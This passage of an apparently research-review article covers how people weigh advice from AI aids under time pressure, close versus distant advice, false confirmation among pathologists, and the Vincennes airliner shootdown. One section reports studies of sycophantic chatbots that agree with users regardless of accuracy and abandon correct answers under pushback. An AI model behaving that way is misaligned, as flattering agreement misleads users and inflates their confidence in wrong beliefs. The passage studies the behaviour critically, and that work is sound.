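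Participants seem to have decided whether to switch mainly by how sure they were. When they had guessed, they changed to the system's answer on 30% of the trials where it was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had felt definite, they changed on 6.7% of trials in both cases. These are shares of all trials, including those where the participant and the system already agreed. When the two disagreed, participants showed slight discernment, switching to a correct answer about half of the time and to a wrong one about 40% of the time.

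Participants would have been more accurate if they had almost always deferred to the system. When a participant and the system disagreed, the system was right about nine times in ten. Participants knew the system was correct 92.3% of the time, but even when they felt definite about their first answers, those answers were correct only 74% of the time. At every viewing time, their final answers were less accurate than the system's.

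A short time limit can also change how thoroughly people search. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured this by having participants move the mouse to uncover parts of an x-ray image, with 5 or 10 seconds per image. The uncovered area shows how much evidence a person gathered before deciding. On half of the trials, participants had help from an aid that was right 85% of the time.

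Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search for target letters in a task that imitated medical screening. As Hua and colleagues summarise the findings, time pressure made people less accurate, but a highly reliable aid reduced the harm. People searched less of the image when they had both a tight limit and the aid. People who expect help take a shortcut by gathering less evidence of their own. This matters little if the aid rarely errs, but it leaves them with less evidence to check the aid against when it is wrong.

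An older experiment, in which people looked for targets in images from a simulated uncrewed aircraft, found this same dependence on quality. People relied more on an automated aid under time pressure, which improved their performance if the aid was highly reliable and hurt it if not. With more time, they tended to ignore even a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. A follow-up suggested that relying on the aid under time pressure helped only with targets that were hard to find.

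### Too little time to reconsider

People take longer to consider advice when it conflicts with their own view. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw an AI's suggestion and decided again. The second decision took 54% as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Participants who took twice as long over the first decision took 26% longer over the second.

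Limiting the time people have to revise a decision does the most harm when the advice contradicts that decision and could change the outcome. Someone with three seconds can confirm a decision that matches the aid's advice, but may not have time to find out why the advice differs. The person will seem to be using the aid normally as long as its advice matches their decisions.

In practice there may be no revision period, because people do not wait for the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied AI support for medical emergencies using short simulated cases. Eighteen participants said that they had considered the system's recommendations, but that these often arrived after they had made an initial decision. Several said that a conflicting recommendation had prompted them to reflect on their decision. An emergency that left no time for reflection would remove this benefit.

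People who answer before seeing advice are less likely to follow it even when there is no deadline. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed participants the verdicts of a real face recognition model that was right on 92.5% of pairs. Participants saw the verdict either together with the faces or only after they had given an answer that contradicted it. They followed it less in the second case, so they accepted fewer wrong verdicts but also rejected more correct ones, and overall accuracy did not detectably change.

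Asking people for an answer before giving them advice helps protect them from bad advice, but it also makes them miss some good advice. How a deadline affects this tradeoff depends on whether it leaves them enough time to reconsider.

### Advice shown with the problem

Many real decision aids show their recommendation from the start, so people have no chance to form a first judgement. They look at the problem, read the advice and decide within a single period. Limiting that period leaves less time to check the recommendation, so one would expect people to rely on it more.

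In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues showed participants an AI's prediction with each case and gave them between 10 and 25 seconds to respond. When the AI was wrong, participants disagreed with it more often if they had more time, and average disagreement was 0.15 higher at 25 seconds than at 10. Rastogi and colleagues explain the result by anchoring, in which people start from the first figure or answer they see and adjust away from it step by step. Adjustment takes effort, so a person who runs out of time stops closer to the starting point.

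On this account, people under time pressure stay close to whichever came first, the advice or their own answer. The results of Cao and colleagues on revision time also fit this explanation.

In two laboratory experiments on luggage screening, participants saw each x-ray for 4.5 or 9 seconds and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and the shorter time made them less accurate whether or not they had an aid. In the second, the aid gave its advice after they had inspected the image, and the shorter time reduced accuracy only for those working without an aid.

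Advice could make up for a poor look at the image when it came afterwards but not when it came first, probably because people who got it afterwards had used the little time they had to inspect the image for themselves. The two orders were tested in separate experiments, though, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed. Shorter time did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

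### Medicines for aliens

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders in one experiment. Online participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An alien could have one best medicine and another that worked less well. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its accuracy was 0.70, counting the inferior medicine as half correct.

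One group of participants saw the recommendation and a short explanation at the same time as the puzzle. A second group gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a fourth group never got advice.

Participants under time pressure saw a clock counting down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. Those who answered first had another 20 seconds to revise. Participants could still answer after the clock ran out.

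In a first experiment with 159 people, the clock appeared in alternate five-minute blocks. It did not significantly increase the acceptance of inferior or wrong advice that came with the puzzle (0.51 without the clock and 0.56 with it, p = 0.13). But participants who had worked with the clock stayed fast for at least a few minutes after it disappeared, apparently out of habit, so the blocks without a clock were a poor comparison.

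The second experiment therefore assigned 316 new participants to work either with the clock or without it for a single block of 20 minutes.

| | No advice | Advice with the puzzle | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no clock | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy, clock | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Inferior or wrong advice accepted, no clock | – | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Inferior or wrong advice accepted, clock | – | 0.59 | 0.44 |
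| Seconds per puzzle, no clock | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle, clock | 44 | 41 | 55 |

When the advice came with the puzzle, time pressure raised the acceptance of inferior or wrong advice by 0.18 (p = 0.008). When people answered before seeing the advice, the increase was 0.08, which could be due to chance. Under time pressure, people accepted significantly more of this advice when it came with the puzzle than when it came after their own answer (p = 0.04).

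It is less certain that the order of the advice changes the effect of time pressure. The increase was 0.10 larger when the advice came first, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published standard errors, is about −0.07 to 0.27, which includes zero. The people who answered before seeing the advice were also under time pressure during both their first answer and their revision. Rushing the first answer may have made them more willing to switch, and rushing the revision less willing, which would leave a small net change.

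Under time pressure, participants accepted more of the flawed advice, but accuracy fell by only 0.03 in each of the two groups that received advice, compared with 0.15 among people without it. Half of the flawed recommendations were for medicines that worked, and a hurried participant could check that such a medicine fitted the symptoms without finding the better one. Swaroop and colleagues did not report how often people accepted the best recommendations. If time pressure made participants follow those more often too, the extra correct answers could have offset many of the mistakes.

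### People who rely on the aid too much

The averages don't show the large and fairly stable differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how much inferior or wrong advice they accepted. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the second ten, with or without time pressure (p < 0.0001 for both).

Under time pressure, the half of participants who accepted less of this advice were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without advice. The other half were more accurate than people without advice but no more accurate than the AI alone. This comparison is partly circular, since people who reject wrong answers will score higher. Swaroop and colleagues therefore also grouped participants by how much of this advice they accepted in the first half of the session, then compared their accuracy in the second half.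 The pattern under time pressure remained.

For people prone to overreliance, a short delay before the advice may be worth the extra time. On hard puzzles under time pressure, their accuracy was 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, the delay only slowed them down. The less reliant group did about equally well either way and worked faster when the advice came with the puzzle. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of the participants who got a mixture of conditions, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

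Swaroop and colleagues found no significant link between overreliance and the main personality traits, enjoyment of demanding thought, or how well people thought they performed under pressure. These measures would not have identified in advance who would rely too much on the aid, but an aid could record how a person responds to its first recommendations and adjust the timing of later ones.

### Deadlines, money and explanations

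A measure of overreliance alone cannot show whether people under pressure follow all advice more or get worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) measured acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, saw an AI's verdict and judged again.

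The verdicts came from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that learns which words go with each kind of review. It was 86% accurate on the full set of test reviews, but Haduong and Smith chose 24 reviews on which it was right half the time. Participants did not know either figure. Their own first answers were 52% correct, barely better than chance.

Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. In the baseline condition, every correct answer earned 50 cents. In the payment condition, every wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the time condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if given within 30 seconds. One group saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, another saw the words that had influenced it highlighted, and a third read a short justification from ChatGPT.

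Haduong and Smith calculated how often people who had been wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who had been right rejected incorrect advice. If a deadline simply made people more willing to follow the AI, the first rate would rise and the second would fall.

Under the deadline, the groups that had explanations switched to correct advice less often and resisted incorrect advice less often. In the ChatGPT group, both declines were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028 for correct advice and p = 0.009 for incorrect advice). Without explanations, the deadline hardly changed the use of correct advice but made people somewhat worse at resisting incorrect advice.

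Haduong and Smith conclude that the deadline made people rely more on the AI. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Greater reliance fits the rise in acceptance of wrong advice, but not the fall in acceptance of correct advice. Together, these changes mean that participants became worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice, whether or not they relied on the AI more overall.

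The evidence for this loss is weaker than the sample size suggests. Each person saw only four incorrect verdicts per payment rule and had usually judged about two of those correctly beforehand, so each person's rate of resistance depends on very few answers. The statistical model that combines the data also treats pressure as a single variable, so it cannot separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the threat of losing money. The accuracy table gives identical figures for all three explanation groups, although the text reports that the ChatGPT group was significantly more accurate.

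People took about 20 seconds per review in the time condition, although they had 30, and about 30 seconds in the other two conditions. A visible countdown may therefore do more than limit people's time, perhaps because it makes them anxious about missing the deadline.

The threat of losing money instead slowed participants down. They spent 40% longer on their first judgement than in the baseline condition and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra time helps little when people do not know what to look for, and many participants looked for typing errors or admitted to guessing.

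The ChatGPT justifications improved both rates in the baseline condition, but time pressure cancelled the improvement, even though explanations might be expected to help people in a hurry by directing their attention to the reason behind the advice. The experimenters had asked ChatGPT to justify whichever verdict the classifier gave, so wrong verdicts came with fluent arguments too. People in a hurry might take that fluency as a sign of quality or skip the argument altogether, when with more time they might notice that it was generic.

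More informative explanations might work better. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested this with people managing uncrewed vehicles. They start from the observations that people use an aid more accurately when they can see more of its reasoning, and that time pressure can make them less accurate and increase their workload. But reading the reasoning also takes time, so an explanation can offset time pressure only if it saves more time in checking the advice than it takes to read. The alien puzzles' one-line explanations may have done this by naming a symptom that participants could verify.

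### Chatbots and human advisors

Most of these aids gave a fixed verdict, and the experimenters often decided in advance when it would be wrong. A chatbot based on a large language model, by contrast, can summarise documents, answer questions and draft the decision, so people can use it in place of their own first look at the problem as well as for a second opinion.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested such a chatbot with 393 people in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Participants read documents that differed in relevance, trustworthiness and point of view, then wrote an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. They had 10 or 30 minutes. They could use the chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

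With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved their essays but did little for the essays of people who began with the chatbot.

A chatbot available from the start therefore worked as a shortcut, which helped when people had too little time to read the documents properly but did harm when they had enough. People who got the chatbot only for the last third of a 10-minute task, after a rushed attempt of their own, did worse than people who had it from the start. This is what one would expect if advice loses its value when it comes too late to use.

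Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in each condition, so they probably would not have noticed the harm themselves. Zhi and colleagues measured the quality of the essays, which shows when the chatbot helped. They did not plant good and bad suggestions in its answers, so their results do not show whether a deadline makes people accept more of the chatbot's mistakes.

Few experiments with a time limit have used human advisors. *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, examined how advice from AI and from human experts influences decisions under time constraints. Buckert and colleagues found a shift towards copying other players in their market game, which suggests that people in a hurry may rely on other people too. In the pathology task of *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance on an AI also rose slightly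 under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55.

The table sets out where each limit fell and what happened when people had less time.

| Study | Source of advice | Step with the limit | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | AI suggestions | First look | Depended on the task |
| Cao and colleagues | AI suggestions | Revision | Less reliance |
| Hua and colleagues | Simulated face recognition, 92.3% accurate | First look | Slightly more reliance; no detectable change in accepting errors |
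| Rieger and Manzey | Highly reliable automated aid | Visual search | People with the aid searched less |
| Luggage screening, advice first | Automated aids of high and low reliability | Inspection, after the advice | Lower accuracy with or without an aid; change in reliance unclear |
| Luggage screening, advice afterwards | Automated aids of high and low reliability | Inspection, before the advice | Lower accuracy only without an aid; change in reliance unclear |
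| *Deciding Fast and Slow* | AI predictions | Looking and considering advice together | More acceptance of wrong advice |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Simulated AI, accuracy 0.70 | Looking and considering advice together | More acceptance of inferior or wrong advice |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice afterwards | Simulated AI, accuracy 0.70 | First answer and revision | No clear change |
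| Haduong and Smith | Older text classifier, right on half of the reviews | Whole task | With ChatGPT explanations, less acceptance of correct advice and more of incorrect advice |
| Zhi and colleagues | Language-model chatbot | Whole task | Early access helped instead of harming; reliance not measured |

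## Advice that opposes the decision-maker's intention

Cautionary advice is advice against an action the decision-maker already intends to take. In the experiments on time pressure, by contrast, people had to find a right answer, and few had any reason to prefer one answer to another. Cautionary advice therefore differs from an estimate of a distance or a verdict on a photograph, and the usual measures can be misleading about its effect.

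### Why an estimate is not an action

Suppose a manager thinks a product launch has an 80% chance of success and will go ahead if the chance is at least 60%. An advisor puts the chance at 40% and recommends cancelling. If the manager gives this advice a weight of 0.3, the estimate falls to 68% and the launch goes ahead. The advice needed a weight above 0.5 to stop it. A researcher who recorded only the decision would think the manager had ignored the advice, even though the change in the estimate shows an ordinary use of it. Another manager, who started at 65%, would cancel after giving the advice the same weight, because the estimate would fall to 57.5%.

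Researchers who study choices often measure the use of advice by counting how often people switch answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had people make 50 predictions with advice from AI and measured the switch fraction, the share of cases in which they changed their first answer to match the AI's. Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice, which can show whether the advice affected people who kept their first answer.

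Commitment is hard to build into an experiment, and participants in judge-advisor experiments rarely have a prior commitment to give up. A student who guessed that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 loses nothing by changing the guess to 1880. Leaders who have announced a plan, spent money on it or persuaded others to join have to give something up to follow a warning. They may reject the warning to avoid that loss rather than because they think poorly of the advice.

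### Near and distant advice

Experiments on estimates can still show how people react to advice that differs a little or a lot from their own judgment. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six such experiments, in which 344 people estimated distances between capitals, the calories in foods or the dates of historical events. A computer created the advice from each person's first estimate. In the first experiment, it added or subtracted between 5% and 75%, and participants believed the resulting figure came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 on the task. Some later experiments used differences of up to 150%.

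Yaniv found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own view, but he sorted the advice into only three broad groups. A later analysis with finer groups showed that people also give little weight to advice very close to their own view. The weight rose steeply at first as the distance grew, peaked when the advice differed from the first estimate by about 64%, and then fell slightly. The rise was clear in all six experiments, but the fall was significant in only three and not in the pooled data (p = 0.125).

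The published coefficients imply that advice gets a weight of about 0.15 when it is 5% away from the judge's first guess, 0.32 at the peak, when it is 64% away, and 0.27 when it is 150% away. A judge who first guesses 1,000 kilometres would move by about 8 kilometres on average after hearing 1,050, by 200 after hearing 1,640 and by 400 after hearing 2,500. Beyond the peak, the judge gives the advice slightly less weight but still moves further, because the advice is further away.

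Social judgement theory, an older account of attitude change, predicts that messages very far from a person's own position produce less change than moderately different ones. Schultze and colleagues did not find this pattern, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to disagree strongly. However, the theory grew out of research on attitudes, which people may want to defend, and few people have a position to defend on a factual question such as the distance from Lisbon to Warsaw.

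Near advice received little weight mostly because people often did not change their estimates at all. In two of the experiments, they kept their first estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was nearest to it, and roughly 20 to 40% of the time when the advice was farther away, depending on the experiment and the advisor's reputation. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat a small difference as no difference, so they see nothing to correct.

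The people who kept their initial estimates had still used the advice. Their confidence rose, and it rose most when the advice was close to their estimates. In the first experiment, confidence no longer rose once the advice differed by more than about 35 to 40%. An unchanged estimate, which counts as a weight of zero, can therefore mean that the judge either dismissed the advice or took it as confirmation.

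Confirmation is useful if the judge is right, but if the judge is wrong and the advisor happens to make a similar mistake, the judge leaves the error uncorrected and stays confident in it.

### When an AI repeats an expert's mistake

Rosbach and colleagues, in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this problem among 28 pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, which can determine whether a later genetic test is reliable. Each person judged 20 images alone, then again after a two-week break with an estimate from a real image-recognition model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second timer.

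The experimenters examined false confirmation, in which wrong advice matches a wrong human judgement. They picked out 78 cases in which the model's figure was within 15 percentage points of the pathologist's first estimate and the two were both too high or both too low. They compared these with 139 cases in which the pathologist's first estimate was also wrong but the model's figure was further from that estimate.

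| | AI near, with a similar error | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the pathologist's first estimate on the final one | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Influence of the AI's figure on the final estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence in the final estimate (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

When the AI's figure resembled the pathologists' own mistake, it influenced them more and they were more confident. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI strengthened the pathologists' existing errors.

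The confidence result is consistent with the findings on near advice about distances and calories, although images on which a person and an AI agree may also look easier. The difference in influence is less certain. When two figures are close together, it is hard to separate their effects on the final answer statistically. The analysis also included only cases in which the final estimate was wrong, so it left out pathologists who corrected their mistake. Nobody judged the images twice without the AI, so some of the apparent shift towards its figure may be normal variation between two readings weeks apart.

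Rosbach and colleagues review other studies with similar results. In a study of recurring ear infections, hardly any doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors. In another study, psychologists more readily accepted an AI's triage recommendations that matched their own judgement. Those who considered themselves more expert were especially sceptical of recommendations that conflicted with their judgement.

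Rosbach and colleagues expected the timer to make false confirmation worse, but they conclude that the timer weakened it. Their evidence is that, without the timer, each extra point of distance between the AI's figure and the pathologist's first estimate left the final estimate 0.65 points further from the AI's figure, compared with 0.56 points with the timer.

But someone who always gave the AI the same weight, whether it agreed with them or not, would also produce a slope like this. A constant weight of 0.35 gives a slope of 0.65, and a constant weight of 0.44 gives 0.56. The simplest reading is that pathologists relied on the AI somewhat more in general when hurried, which the rise in their average reliance also suggests. Comparing near and distant advice could have separated the two explanations, but the researchers did not repeat that comparison for the timed and untimed images. It is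 therefore still unclear whether hurry changes how experts treat an AI that contradicts them.

### AI that agrees with its user

The pathologists' model gave advice that matched their mistakes by accident. Large language models often agree with users whether or not the users are right, a tendency known as sycophancy. An advisor's agreement is evidence that a plan is good only if the advisor is less likely to endorse bad plans. If an advisor endorses 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, an endorsement triples the odds that a plan is good. If the advisor endorses 90% of both, an endorsement leaves the odds unchanged, but a user who doesn't know this will feel just as reassured.

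*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly logical user can grow more confident in a wrong belief when an AI chooses examples that fit it. The task was to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose a user believes the rule is "even numbers going up by two" when it is really "any increasing numbers", and the AI gives only examples that fit the user's guess, such as 8, 10, 12. A user who assumes the examples are drawn at random from the true rule will grow more confident with each one, because the narrow rule would produce such examples far more often than the broad one. Random examples of the true rule would soon include something like 3, 11, 40 and expose the mistake. In the experiment, the confidence of 105 people who worked with a default chatbot rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds (p = 0.009).

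In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also studied agreement, comparing replies that took the user's side in a personal conflict with replies that disapproved. In two of their experiments, participants imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint, the agreeing chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

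| Effect of agreement compared with disapproval (7-point scales) | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also preferred the AI that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

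The same results can also be read as evidence about opposing advice. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the messages that participants wrote to the other person contained an apology or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. People trusted the disapproving AI less, yet their view of their own conduct was closer to the one it expressed. In the second experiment, participants also trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but these replies affected their judgement as much as replies they attributed to a person. Lower trust in an advisor evidently does not always reduce its influence, which complicates the idea that emotions change the use of advice mainly by changing trust.

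It is uncertain how much of the difference came from disapproval, because there was no neutral group. Agreement may have made people more sure of their positions, disapproval may have made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has a better design for separating these effects. It includes an agreeing AI, an impartial one that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, one that offers counterarguments.

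The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. Having a real stake may make people harder to persuade, but these conflicts were also more ambiguous than the imagined ones, and people discussed them in a conversation instead of getting a single reply. All the conflicts had already happened, so advice could help people repair some of the damage, for example by apologizing, but couldn't prevent it as a warning is meant to.

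Political opinions seem to respond to agreement in much the same way. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. People's views became more extreme and more certain after they talked with chatbots that agreed with them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a weaker effect on certainty. Their 200 participants discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stricter moderation of social media with one of four versions of the same model. One version had no special instructions, one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable. In a separate test without participants, a simulated user repeatedly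 pushed each version towards a wrong answer.

| | Accuracy first | Default | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers left after pushback | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which the person's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which the opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions in which the person's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

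The accuracy-first version was the most reliable but the least popular. People rated their trust in it at 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.26 for the default version, and were less satisfied with it. Making the model more agreeable than the default did not raise its ratings, probably because the default already agreed with users much of the time.

People's opinions changed about equally often with all four versions. The accuracy-first version was more likely than the default to leave them less confident (p = 0.007), but the overall difference between the four versions just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Oddly, confidence also fell more often with the strongly agreeable version than with the default. The instructions changed both the model's tone and how readily it disagreed, so Naveed and Fain cannot tell which people disliked. If it was the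 tone, an AI might be able to deliver an unwelcome opinion without losing trust.

Research with human advisors has found that people come to trust advisors who often agree with them more than those who don't, and are then more influenced by them. This happens especially when people never learn who was right, but also when they do. An advisor who rightly objects several times in a row could therefore have less influence when the most important objection comes, unless earlier outcomes have proved the advisor right. By then, a user who can choose between AIs may have switched to a more agreeable one.

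### Advice not to act

Little research treats "don't do it" as a separate kind of advice. In *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) compared it with recommending an option, giving information about the options and suggesting how to decide. People mainly wanted information. According to the British Psychological Society, they welcomed a recommendation for an option only in certain circumstances, such as when they had asked an expert for one. Dalal and Bonaccio therefore suggest that advisors should always supply information with a recommendation. That seems sensible for warnings too, but preferring a kind of advice does not show that people will act on it.

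Two experiments on investing come closer to measuring behaviour. Participants repeatedly chose between two investments and could ask an advisor which to pick. They followed advice to take the riskier option more readily than advice to take the safer one, but only when the advice was good and came with an explanation. If people who already have a plan share this bias, good advice to be cautious would persuade them less than equally good advice to take a risk. But these participants could ask before choosing, so the advice did not have to change a decision they had already made.

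Decision-makers may also have good reason to discount cautious advice. Dana and Cain, in *Advice versus choice*, conclude from a review of research that advisors with no financial interest tend to recommend more cautious choices than they would make for themselves. A warning carries little information when the advisor warns about nearly everything.

Suppose a leader thinks a plan has a 25% chance of failing, and an advisor warns about 90% of the plans that would fail. If the advisor also warns about 20% of the plans that would succeed, a warning should raise the leader's estimate of failure to 60%. If the advisor warns about 60% of the plans that would succeed, the estimate should rise only to 33%, and a leader who proceeds despite the warning may have understood it.

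### Warnings under pressure

None of the studies cited here had people commit to a course of action, put them under pressure and then warned them against it. The closest studies of emotion, stress and time pressure each leave out at least one of these steps.

| Pressure | Nearest evidence | What the studies cited here did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Students gave almost no weight to advice from a colleague who had made them angry | Anger that the warning itself provokes |
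| Anxiety | Anxious people gave more weight to advice on estimates | Warnings to people who fear the consequences of holding back as much as those of acting |
| Acute stress | Navy students gave way more often to a partner who disagreed; stressed readers became less worried by articles about a chemical | Warnings against a plan the stressed person has made |
| Lost sleep | Tired students relied more on a mediocre advisor, but checked a decision aid more carefully | Any advice against an intended action |
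| Time pressure | People switched answers after an AI disagreed about faces or hotel reviews | Too little time to reconsider a costly commitment |

The missing evidence matters most where existing findings suggest opposite effects. Anxiety might make a leader more receptive to a warning, but it might equally make the leader hold on to a plan they expect to end the danger. Time pressure could also work either way. People can rely more on advice after a hurried first look, and in one luggage-screening experiment, an aid made up for hurry when its advice followed the person's own inspection. But a leader has usually settled on a plan before a warning arrives, and people with little time to revise tend to keep their first answer.

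Research on how people handle evidence tends to support the second outcome. Among the studies that Rosbach and colleagues review, criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, and a visible timer increased confirmation bias in legal judgements, but a study of software testers found no significant effect. The people in these studies were weighing evidence, with no advisor advising them against what they intended to do.

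The experiments on agreeable AI, by contrast, include an advisor who openly disagrees, but the researchers set no deadline and did not try to make participants angry, anxious or stressed.

An experiment on warnings would need participants to choose a plan and put some of their own money or effort into it before receiving the warning. Some warnings should be sound and others mistaken, to test whether people can tell them apart rather than always or never abandoning their plans. The experimenters would also have to record both the decision and the person's estimate of the risk before and after the warning, to distinguish people who dismissed the warning from those who believed it and went ahead anyway.

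## AI advice in military crises

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the data to the crew. The official investigation shows how a commander who was preparing to fire dealt with a doubt about his target, a situation that none of the experiments described so far reproduced. It does not support citing the case as an example of people rejecting a computer's advice or of people trusting a computer too much, though writers on military AI have done both.

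### What the Vincennes crew believed

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with his superiors' comments. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Its route led towards the Vincennes, which was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend and of F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas. The airliner's pilot did not answer the ship's radio warnings, probably because he was busy with the climb and not listening to the emergency frequency.

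The ship's recordings differ from what the crew reported at the time.

| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude at firing** | 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| **Speed at firing** | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| **Identification signal** | Only a Mode III code, which any aircraft can send | A Mode II code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |

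The identification error probably began when one operator left his equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had departed. The equipment seems to have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the airliner on the ship's large screens.

The altitude error is harder to explain, because the petty officer who reported a descent had a readout in front of him that would have shown a climb. Fogarty suggested that he had confused altitude with distance, which was falling, or that others had mistaken his distance reports for altitudes. Two Navy medical officers thought that stress had led him to distort the data to fit the attack he expected. Nobody had measured his stress, so this is a later interpretation of his behaviour.

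*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes another possibility, that Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. In that case, anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard about an aircraft that really was descending. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but his timeline records an operator opening track 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away.

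Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he held back at that point. He heard reports that the aircraft was descending only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

His superiors disagreed about how much those reports mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought they might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

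### The warning the captain heard

Two or three minutes before the ship fired, an officer who had seen the aircraft climbing slowly jumped up and told the captain, Rogers, that it was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The US Department of Defense report mentions no further discussion, and Crowe noted that nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

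The doubt concerned an action the captain had already told his superiors he intended to take, so it is close to cautionary advice. It was also brief, and it competed with reports of a threat that colleagues repeated at every opportunity and eventually shouted. The captain's reaction does not show how he would have responded to a fuller warning that pointed to the climbing altitude on the display.

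The crew had classed the aircraft as "unidentified, assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14. Crowe argued that the captain would have had to treat it in much the same way without the F-14 label, because nobody had shown that it was harmless. This default also worked against the officer who objected, because under such a rule doubt about the identification is not enough to stop an attack.

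On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members recalled recognising the aircraft as a regular civilian flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat to his own ship, partly because of its course, and turned his attention elsewhere.

### Did the crew reject the computer's advice?

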